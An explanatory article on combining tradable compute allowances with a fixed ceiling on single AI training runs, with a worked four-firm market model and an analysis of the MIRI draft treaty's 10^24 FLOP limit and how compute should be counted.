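# Fixed limits on single AI training runs combined with tradable compute allowances

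## What is capped, what is traded, and why the two are separated

A two-tier compute regime is a design for a law or treaty on artificial intelligence that sets two limits. The first caps the total computing power, or compute, that everyone under the regime may use in a given period. The regulator splits that total into compute allowances, which firms or states can buy and sell. The second, a per-run ceiling, caps the size of any single training run, the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Allowances cannot raise this ceiling, so a company that bought every allowance on the market could train more models, run more experiments or serve more customers, but its largest run would have to stay under the same ceiling as everyone else's. The design is meant to let compute move to whoever has the best use for it without letting anyone buy their way to the largest run in the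 world.

### What counts as a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second, for example, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A per-run ceiling limits the total, so a developer cannot get around it by using slower chips for longer.

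Compute appeals to regulators because they can find and count it. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and very few companies can make those chips. A government can also withhold chips much more easily than ideas or datasets.

Where a run begins and ends is less obvious. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then improve it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together called post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many downstream developers also fine-tune the same model. A recital to the EU AI Act instead adds together the compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.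 *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and proposes counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, largely to close a loophole around distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The case for counting only pre-training compute was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning. The choice matters much more for a hard limit than for a reporting rule. Frontier models exceed the reporting threshold either way, but under a hard limit a developer could pre-train up to the limit and then use the compute it bought on any stage the law does not count.

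AI companies use their chips mostly for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, with wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP, because they keep the hardware busier than experiments do.

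Besides research, OpenAI uses compute to serve users, which is known as inference. It split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs took the same share of research compute as in 2024, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

That fraction is much of the reason for a separate ceiling on single runs. A developer in this position could make its largest run many times bigger without buying any allowances, by pausing experiments and turning some customers away. A cap on its total compute would not prevent this. The size of the largest run and total compute can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while the total compute used to develop it, including experiments,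 was probably larger.

### How large frontier runs are

The largest known training run is Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely used public database of AI models. That figure is probably out of date. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that rate over sixteen months gives a largest run of around 4×10^27 FLOP, though individual developers don't always follow the trend, as GPT-5 showed. Outsiders also have to estimate most of these numbers. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it expects to be right within a factor of three, and "speculative" when it could be off by a factor of thirty, so a legal ceiling would have to rely on developers'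 own records.

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips ("H100-equivalents"). Running at 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 11 to 26 days. It would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one draft treaty, in about an hour.

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. On the same assumptions, a year of that capacity, used only for training, would be enough for 16 to 38 runs of Grok 4's size or one run 16 to 38 times as large. Under an allowance market, both plans would require the same number of allowances.

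### Carbon permits and the highest bidder

The trading half of the design comes from cap-and-trade, a method of pollution control. A regulator caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets polluters trade them. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €20 and another would have to spend €60. The first cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare permit to the second at a price in between. Total emissions stay the same, and the factories together save €40. The regulator does not need to know either factory's costs to achieve this gain from trade. The European Union has run the largest such market for carbon since 2005. As Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, the EU issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%.

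Carbon dioxide is unusually well suited to a cap with tradable permits. A tonne of it warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a Polish power station or a Spanish cement works, and whether the emitter is large or small. Only the total matters, so the regulator can fix the total and ignore who ends up with the permits.

Compute is different if the danger lies in very large runs. A thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP use the same number of allowances as one run of 10^27 FLOP. But scaling laws relate a model's abilities to the compute used to train it, so the single large run should produce a far more capable model than any of the small ones. The harm therefore depends on how buyers divide their allowances among runs, and a market that limits only total compute can meet its cap while the largest runs keep growing.

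Christoph, who proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, says one advantage is that the market would direct scarce frontier compute to the uses people value most. If value is measured by willingness to pay, those uses may well be the leading developer's. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a recent twelve-month period. OpenAI would almost certainly outbid MiniMax in an open auction.

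Not every sale of allowances to the leading developer is dangerous. The developer might buy them to answer more customers' questions, in which case the trade works as intended. But an allowance costs the same if the buyer wants it for a larger training run, and the seller has no reason to ask. With a per-run ceiling, the regulator doesn't need to know the buyer's motives to limit the size of runs.

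The scheme caps total compute as well as the size of single training runs because a limit on run size alone would not restrict how many runs a developer carries out at the maximum size, how many experiments it does in search of better algorithms, or how many copies of the finished model it operates. Those depend on total compute. Allowances under the total cap are tradable because fixed quotas would leave some holders with allowances they barely use while others turned away valuable work.

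Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, so they would use thresholds mainly to decide which models deserve a closer look. A large run may turn out to be harmless. Small runs can also produce remarkable results, as when AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures tied to compute, provided regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. A limit that developers cannot raise by buying allowances is compatible with that view, as long as the regulator can change it.

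### Four ways to restrain the trade

The hard ceiling has several softer relatives. The numbers here are only illustrations.

- A hard per-run ceiling: with the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP, a firm that holds allowances for 10^27 may carry out ten runs of the maximum size, but never one run ten times larger.
- A trading ratio above one: at two to one, a firm that wants to use 10^26 FLOP of bought compute must give up allowances for 2×10^26, and the extra allowances disappear.
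- A holding limit: no firm, counting its affiliates, may own or use more than a fifth of the year's allowances.
- Separate permits for large runs: the regulator issues ten permits a year for runs above 10^26 FLOP, and nobody can get one by handing in ordinary allowances.

A fixed limit on training runs and a trading ratio restrain different things. A trading ratio makes bought allowances more expensive, and a developer that expects billions from a record-breaking run can decide to pay the higher price. The ratio also does not affect the allowances a firm received at the start. Regulators can apply it more narrowly, for instance only to transfers to large holders, but those holders can still choose to pay. Christoph's proposal includes a similar device, a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a run requires according to independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards.

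A holding limit bounds the largest run only very loosely, because a firm could use everything it holds on a single run. Final runs take up such a small share of a developer's compute that a limit high enough for its ordinary business would allow a run many times larger than its current ones. The drafter also has to decide whose holdings count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a limit on chip ownership would bind Microsoft or Amazon long before it reached OpenAI or Anthropic.

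Separate permits for large runs limit how many take place. They limit the size of each run only if they state a maximum, which then acts as a second ceiling for the few permit holders. If holders can sell permits to one another, large runs again go to the highest bidder, though in a smaller market.

### Two tests

Two questions apply to every one of these designs. The first is how much of the gain from trade survives. Take the total value that users get from their compute in three situations: with the original allowances and no trade, with free trade, and under the design in question. Then

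share of gains kept = (value under the design − value with no trade) ÷ (value with free trade − value with no trade).

If users get a value of 100 without trade, 140 with free trade and 130 with trade under a ceiling, the ceiling preserves 30 of the 40 gained from free trade, or 75%. Value means what the users themselves would pay, so it excludes harm to other people. Because that harm is the reason for having a ceiling, a design that scores below 100% may still be the better one.

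The second question is what happens to concentration at the frontier. Answering it requires three measures: the size of the largest run, the number of runs at the ceiling, and the leader's share of all compute. A single measure would mislead because a ceiling lowers the size of the largest run by construction, but the developers it holds back may cluster just below it, and the leader may still buy a growing share of the remaining compute.

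A limit that binds one or two developers in its first year may bind dozens a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the historical median was three. But the number of models above any fixed level grows quickly. Grok 3 was the first in the dataset above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. If trends continue without a ceiling, the median projection is around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

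The leading developer's share of AI compute depends on which total it is measured against. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Its share of the compute used by the five leading developers was about 28%, based on median estimates. A treaty could use either measure, but switching between them could make the same market look open or closed.

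### What exists

No country is known to operate a two-tier scheme for compute. The EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 set compute thresholds, but a developer that met the resulting obligations could train as large a model as it liked. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP.

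Proposals go further, usually with either a limit on single runs or a market in allowances. *Article IV* of a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Christoph's permit scheme has an aggregate cap and a market but no limit on the size of a single run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes a market, to reward efficiency and reopen the field to academics and smaller companies that cannot afford to compete on scale.

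In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, nations use compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year. They also pause development in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts. This pause limits what a system can do, which is harder to measure than the size of a training run.

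The combination is older outside AI. Regulators and negotiators have limited both individual units and the total in the same rules for power plants, fishing boats and missiles. Most of the evidence on how the two limits work together comes from these cases.

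## Four firms trade compute under a per-run ceiling

In this hypothetical example, four firms, A to D, share an aggregate cap of 100 units of compute. A unit could be any amount, but if it were 10^25 FLOP, the cap would be 10^27 FLOP. The regulator gives each firm 25 allowances, each covering one unit.

The firms differ in what they can earn from compute, and every firm gets less out of each extra unit than out of the one before. To a firm that already uses q units, a little more compute is worth, per unit and in millions of dollars:

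- 100 − q for A, the leading developer
- 70 − q for B
- 50 − q for C
- 40 − q for D

Without trade, each firm uses its own 25 units. The value of a unit to A falls from 100 at the start to 75 at the end, an average of 87.5, so A's compute is worth 2,187.5. The same calculation gives 1,437.5 for B, 937.5 for C and 687.5 for D. Total value is 5,250.

When the firms can trade at a price p, A buys compute until another unit is worth only p to it, which happens at 100 − p units. B stops at 70 − p, C at 50 − p and D at 40 − p. Together they want 260 − 4p units. Only 100 are available, so the price settles at 40. A uses 60 units, B 30 and C 10, while D sells its whole allowance and stops training. Total value rises to 6,300, a gain from trade of 1,050. For anyone worried about concentration, the drawback is that A now uses 60% of the compute.

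### Adding the ceiling

Suppose for now that each firm puts all its compute into a single training run. A per-run ceiling of 45 units then limits the whole firm. A has to stop at 45, and B, C and D will take the 15 units it gives up only if the price falls to 35. At that price, B uses 35 units, C uses 15 and D uses 5. Total value is 6,150, so 900 of the original 1,050 gain from trade remains, or 86%.

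At 45 units, A would pay 55 for one more, but an allowance costs 35. The difference of 20 is the shadow price of the ceiling, which is the most A would pay, on top of the price of the allowance, for permission to make the run one unit larger.

| Ceiling | Use by A / B / C / D | Allowance price | A's shadow price | Total value | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 30 / 10 / 0 | 40 | 0 | 6,300 | 100% |
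| 45 | 45 / 35 / 15 / 5 | 35 | 20 | 6,150 | 86% |
| 35 | 35 / 35 / 20 / 10 | 30 | 35 | 5,875 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0 to 15 | 60 to 75 | 5,250 | 0% |

A ceiling of 35 limits B as well as A, since B would otherwise use about 38 units at the lower price. At 25, four runs of the maximum size use up the cap, leaving nothing to trade. Below 25, the firms would have spare allowances, the price would drop to zero, and the aggregate cap would no longer limit them.

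Lowering the ceiling from 60 to 45 reduces total value by 150. Lowering it to 35 loses another 275, and going from 35 to 25 loses 625 more. The early steps lose little because, under free trade, A's last unit is worth about 40 to A and about 40 to whoever would use it instead. A ceiling of 59 therefore reduces total value by less than 1. As the ceiling falls, A gives up units it values more, and they go to firms with less and less use for them. The ceiling also starts to limit B at 37.5 and C at 27.5, so the best remaining buyers drop out one after another. The step from 26 to 25 alone loses 94, because A, B and C each give up a unit they value at roughly 75, 45 and 25, and all three units go to D, which values them at about 16 or 17 each.

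On these numbers, a regulator could shrink the largest run by a quarter and give up only a seventh of the gain from trade. But this depends on value declining smoothly. Suppose some task worth 300 requires a model trained on at least 60 units. The task would raise the gain from trade to 1,350, and a ceiling of 59 would immediately remove 300 of that, more than a fifth. If important abilities appear suddenly at some scale, the first tightening of the ceiling could cause the largest loss. Those abilities may also be the ones the regulator wants to prevent or delay.

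### When A can split its compute

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each firm does only one run. Suppose instead that A can split its compute among several runs without loss. Under a ceiling of 45, it could train one model with 45 units and another with 15. A still wants 60 units, so the price stays at 40, the other firms make the same choices as under free trade, and the full gain of 1,050 remains. The largest run falls from 60 units to 45, but A's share of the compute is still 60%.

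Other cases fall between these two. Suppose each unit A uses beyond the first 45 is worth 10 less than it would have been in one larger run. A then uses 52.5 units, the price is 37.5, and 89% of the gain remains. Once the loss from splitting reaches 20 a unit, which is the shadow price, A stops at 45, as in the table. A ceiling directly limits the size of a run, but it limits the leader's share only to the extent that compute outside that run loses value.

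Real developers already use most of their compute to run experiments and serve customers, so the case with splitting is probably closer to how a market would behave.

Firm A might be able to split its compute without loss because it has other uses that are just as profitable. In that case the ceiling works as intended, because nobody trains a 60-unit model. Or A might have found a way to make several small runs add up to a large one. The regulator's records would look the same in both cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises this problem for a related proposal to limit how many chips can work together. A developer could break a training run into sub-tasks that each obey the limit but together exceed it. The paper therefore proposes using such limits only alongside mechanisms that track or restrict total compute. An aggregate cap helps, but not much if the developer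 can buy 60 of the 100 allowances.

### The general problem

The same reasoning works for any number of firms and uses. Let x_ij be the compute that firm i puts into use j, and let V_i be the value firm i gets from all its uses taken together. V_i covers the uses jointly because the worth of an experiment can depend on the size of the run it prepares for. With an aggregate cap Q and a per-run ceiling c, the problem is to

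maximise Σ_i V_i(x_i1, x_i2, …)

subject to Σ_i Σ_j x_ij ≤ Q

and x_ij ≤ c for every training run.

Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that measures how much total value would rise if the regulator relaxed that constraint by one unit. Call the multiplier on the cap λ and the multiplier on the ceiling for a particular run μ_ij. If extra compute is worth less and less, as in the example, the best allocation satisfies, for every run that takes place,

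marginal value of compute in the run = λ + μ_ij.

For a run below the ceiling, μ_ij is zero. With the ceiling at 45 and one run per firm, A's marginal value is 55, the sum of λ = 35 and μ = 20. The marginal value for B, C and D is 35. When A can split its compute without loss, μ is zero even for a run of exactly 45 units, because A would gain nothing from a larger run.

A competitive market reaches this allocation on its own. The classic result comes from Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972), which covers polluters whose emissions drift to several places, each with its own pollution limit. In the proof as set out in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983), the regulator issues a separate batch of permits for each place, and competitive trading produces permit prices equal to the multipliers on the limits.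 The polluters then meet all the limits at the lowest possible total cost, regardless of who received the permits at the start.

A two-tier compute regime differs from Montgomery's in that only one of its limits has a market. Firms can trade allowances, so λ appears as a price, but μ doesn't because nobody can trade permission to exceed the ceiling. Trading still produces the best allocation that the two limits permit, because a firm that takes the price as given and obeys the ceiling will choose its compute by the condition above. But marginal values are no longer equal. A would pay D 40 for a unit that is worth 35 to D, but the law forbids A to use it in its largest run. To learn what the ceiling costs, the regulator would have to ask the firms that it limits, and they have an incentive to exaggerate.

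The starting allocation still doesn't affect who uses what, as long as the law limits how much compute firms use, not how much they buy. A rule that no firm may buy more than 20 allowances has the same effect as a ceiling of 45 if each firm starts with 25. But if the regulator had given A 60 allowances, A could keep them all. Krupnick and colleagues found a similar flaw in another of Montgomery's schemes, in which no trade could increase pollution anywhere, even where the air was cleaner than the standard required. Trading under that rule reached the lowest cost only from certain starting allocations, and sometimes from none. They showed that the problem disappears if trades only have to keep pollution within the standard.

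The closest match in the pollution literature is what Tietenberg (1995), in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters*, calls regulatory tiering. American power plants could trade sulfur allowances nationwide, but a plant that bought them still had to obey local air quality rules when it used them. Tietenberg expected the local rules to block very few trades, if any, because the national programme cut emissions so deeply. He thought their main benefit was political, because they reassured people that trading would not ruin their local air. A per-run ceiling could provide similar reassurance. But to shrink the largest run, it has to block something the leading developer wants to do, so it must cost more than a rule that almost never applies.

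### Who pays for the ceiling

Firm A loses less than one might expect. The next table shows how each firm fares when it uses one run, measured as the value of the compute it uses, minus what it pays for allowances, plus what it earns from selling them.

| Firm | No trade | Free trade | Ceiling 54 | Ceiling 45 | Ceiling 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,187.5 | 2,800 | 2,840 | 2,787.5 | 2,587.5 |
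| B | 1,437.5 | 1,450 | 1,462 | 1,487.5 | 1,537.5 |
| C | 937.5 | 1,050 | 1,022 | 987.5 | 950 |
| D | 687.5 | 1,000 | 952 | 887.5 | 800 |
| Total | 5,250 | 6,300 | 6,276 | 6,150 | 5,875 |

A ceiling of 45 costs A 12.5 and D 112.5, even though D stays far below the ceiling. A loses the 112.5 it would have made on its last 15 units after paying for them, but it saves 100 by buying its other 20 allowances at 35 instead of 40. B also pays less for allowances and gains overall, even under a ceiling of 35 that limits its own run. C and D sell allowances, so the lower price hurts them.

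A does better under a ceiling of 54, or any ceiling between 46 and 60, than under free trade. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2000), in *Supplementarity*, found the same effect in the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The European Union wanted to limit how far industrialised countries could meet their targets by buying permits from abroad. In Ellerman and Sue Wing's model, the United States would have made 53% of its cuts at home under free trade. Any rule requiring a share between 53% and 84% reduced its total costs, although the United States opposed such rules. The limit held down demand for permits as effectively as a cartel of buyers would have, without collusion or any attempt to influence the price, and permit exporters bore the loss.

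Support from leading developers is therefore not good evidence that a proposed compute ceiling is strict. They may like a mild one because it makes allowances cheaper. A small firm's interests also depend on whether it buys or sells allowances. A university that wants to buy compute gains from the ceiling, while a country that planned to sell most of its allowances loses and might ask for more of them before it signs a treaty.

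A regulator could auction the allowances and give the revenue to the public. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues to auction permits for building compute and robots and distribute the revenue to citizens as a dividend. In the four-firm example, an auction of all 100 allowances would raise 4,000 without a ceiling and 3,500 with a ceiling of 45. Citizens would receive 500 less in dividends, much more than the fall of 150 in total value, while all four firms, including A, would gain. The ceiling may still be worthwhile for citizens if it makes them safer.

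These transfers happen only if the ceiling reduces A's demand. If A can split its compute without loss, the price doesn't change and there are no transfers.

### A buyer large enough to move the price

So far every firm has taken the price as given. That is a strange assumption about a firm that buys 35 of the 40 allowances that change hands. Hahn (1981), in *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits*, worked out what happens when one large firm knows that it affects the price and the others ignore their own influence. The model became well known through his 1984 article *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*. Applied to a buyer of compute, his condition says that the large firm stops buying when

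marginal value − price = allowances bought × rise in price per extra allowance.

In the example, each extra allowance A buys raises the price by about 0.33, and A pays the higher price on everything it buys. It therefore buys only 28 allowances and stops at 53 units of compute instead of 60. At that point, one more unit would be worth 47 to A, although the price is only about 37.7. The market still achieves 97% of the gain from free trade.

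A ceiling of 53 would also benefit A most if A took the price as given. With market power, A keeps to that limit on its own, so ceilings above 53 make no difference to it. Under any lower ceiling, A buys up to the limit, with the same results as in the tables. Market power already reduces the gain from trade by 33, so a ceiling of 45 reduces it by a further 117 rather than the full 150.

Hahn's main finding was that the starting allocation matters once a firm has market power. A large buyer holds back less if it has less to buy. A uses 48 units if it starts with no allowances, 53 if it starts with 25, and 60 if it starts with 60, at which point the distortion vanishes. If it starts with more than 60, it becomes a large seller, which sells too little and pushes the price up. A developer that receives roughly the allowances it needs has little influence on the price, however big it is. A ceiling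 of 45 also removes the effect of the starting allocation, since A would use exactly 45 units whether it started with none of the allowances or all of them.

In principle, a regulator could remove the distortion by giving the large firm exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, doubts that regulators often have the information or political freedom to do this. With several large traders, each would have to receive its own competitive amount. Under a treaty, the large trader might also be a government. Montero points out that a country can influence the world price even if it leaves trading to many small firms, for instance by taxing permit exports to push the price up. A government that wanted cheap compute allowances could tax its own developers' purchases to push the price down.

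The basic model leaves out competition between the firms for customers, which matters a great deal in AI. Hahn assumed that the large firm cares only about the cost of permits and its own use of them. A leading developer might also want B to have less compute. It could buy more allowances than it can use and leave them idle, so that B has to train a smaller model. A per-run ceiling would not stop it, because idle allowances do not make any run larger. Preventing this would require a holding limit or a rule that unused allowances return to the market.

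## A fixed limit with no trading: the MIRI draft agreement

In the four-firm example, every firm obeyed a single numerical ceiling. A treaty also has to define what the number counts and give each government a way to check on the others. The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI published a short guide to the proposal, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

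The draft has the same training limits as the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains a hard per-run ceiling but no cap on total compute and no market. The main rules are:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from the coalition's technical body, which monitors them. They may only use training methods on an approved list.
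- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

The hardware rule supports the limits on runs by slowing developers outside the monitored facilities. At their rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 in under three hours, so inspectors there have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

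### Why the limit is so low

The draft limits a training run to 10^24 FLOP, which costs around a million dollars. The Grok 4 run was 500 times the limit, and the largest run today may be about 4,000 times the limit if the trend described earlier has held. The limit would have ruled out even some open models that were behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24). It is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, a California law.

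In a separate post, MIRI explained that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't answer this, because they forecast how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do in the world, and they apply only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It also expected any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, during which developers would learn to get more out of 10^24 FLOP.

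One argument for a higher ceiling is that inspectors are much more likely to notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but MIRI gave this little weight.

These are good reasons for a low ceiling, given MIRI's view of the danger, but they don't show that it should be exactly 10^24. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses and describes the ceiling as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence below it with the algorithms available when the treaty starts. Someone who thinks the danger begins at a much larger scale could raise the ceiling and accept the rest of the treaty.

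### What counts as a run

The draft defines a training run as any process that uses learning or search to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, but not running a finished model. The definition therefore largely closes the loophole created by counting only pre-training.

Developers also can't reduce their count by switching to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip perform more operations per second. The count is the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

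Post-training has a separate limit because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. A treaty could not recall them, but it could prevent large improvements to them. The draft therefore treats any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. The commentary presents this as a rule for old models, but the definition covers new ones too. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a new model but only 10^23 FLOP for a reinforcement learning run, which is a tight restriction now that reinforcement learning uses so much compute.

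The draft defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which leaves unclear whether repeated rounds of further training on the same model count as one run or several. The definitions do not mention distillation, which is training a small model on a larger one's outputs. This counts as a training run, but the definitions give no reason to add the compute used to train the larger model.

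### Which computations belong together

A ceiling needs a rule for adding up related computations, because otherwise the size of a run depends on how the developer divides and labels its work. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 6×10^23 FLOP and uses another 1×10^23 to generate text with it. It then trains a smaller model on that text with 4×10^23 and fine-tunes the smaller model with 0.5×10^23. The smaller model's official size could be any of these:

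| What the regulator counts | Total for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Its largest single run | 4×10^23 |
| All of its own training | 4.5×10^23 |
| Its own training and the text generated for it | 5.5×10^23 |
| All of the above and the training of the larger model | 1.15×10^24 |

Only the last method puts the model over the ceiling. The others could allow a series of models, each built on the one before, with no single total reaching 10^24.

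European regulators faced the same question when applying the AI Act's thresholds. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, their guidelines keep the broad count from the Act's recital. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, for a distilled model, regulators also count the compute used for the original. In the example, the smaller model's total would be 1.15×10^24 FLOP if the regulator treated it as a distillation of the larger one.

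The EU is more lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that these companies come under the rules for general-purpose models only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This is reasonable when exceeding the threshold means extra paperwork. Under a ban, the same exemption would let a developer legally train a model from 9×10^23 FLOP to 1.2×10^24.

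An earlier proposal for limits on training runs went much further than the EU by counting all the computation that contributed to a model. This would include the computation behind any base model the developer started from, any model that generated some of the training data, the models used to make those, and so on. The count would go back to September 2021. Developers would not have to trace the computation behind data that provably existed before then.

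How developers divide up their work doesn't matter under this method, because each new model inherits the totals of the models it came from. But the totals can only grow, so anyone who built on a base model of 9×10^23 FLOP could add only 10^23, even years later. Recent web pages also contain a lot of AI-written text, so a developer that trained on them might have to count the compute behind chatbots it had never used, whose makers may not publish the figures.

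A workable rule would probably count more compute than the MIRI definition does, but less than a model's full causal history. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. For a hard ceiling, it would make sense to add the full compute of any model whose outputs the developer deliberately trains on, and to ignore AI text that happens to be in a web scrape. Any such rule will need regular revision. Erben and colleagues said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, because reasoning models had since blurred the boundaries between stages of development.

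The draft already has a rule of this kind for hardware, but not in its definition of a training run. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have fast enough connections or work together on the same task, and owners may not break up a cluster to escape monitoring.

### How a ceiling ages

Even with a perfect definition, a FLOP ceiling becomes less strict over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an original ceiling of C would have to fall to C/3^t after t years to keep the same limit on capability. The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to shrink equally fast.

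| Years after the start | Compute that matches 10^24 FLOP at the start | Hardware that matches 16 H100s at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 | 0.07 |

Within three years, even a single H100 would need monitoring. After a little over four years, runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, could produce models that once required 10^24 FLOP. If the ceiling stayed the same, a legal run would match Grok 4 in less than six years.

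The true rate may well be higher, since MIRI's post refers to newer data that show a much faster trend. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute alone. MIRI chose 10^24 partly as a buffer, since it was about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art at the time. Threefold progress a year would use up that buffer in one year.

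A treaty can respond by lowering the limit or by slowing the research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes the first approach. The draft treaty bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulates those above 10^21, and has governments meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. The stated reason for the review is that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The draft does not ban research.

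Lowering the ceiling works only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those. A commenter on MIRI's post made a similar point with an extreme case. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for a superintelligence, anyone with a single H100 could train one in little more than a day, and inspectors could not realistically prevent it.

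The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across sites outside the monitored facilities, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. The list of approved methods also helps detect violations, since an unfamiliar algorithm in a monitored run suggests that someone has been doing forbidden research. The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because limiting compute alone would leave progress from research unrestricted.

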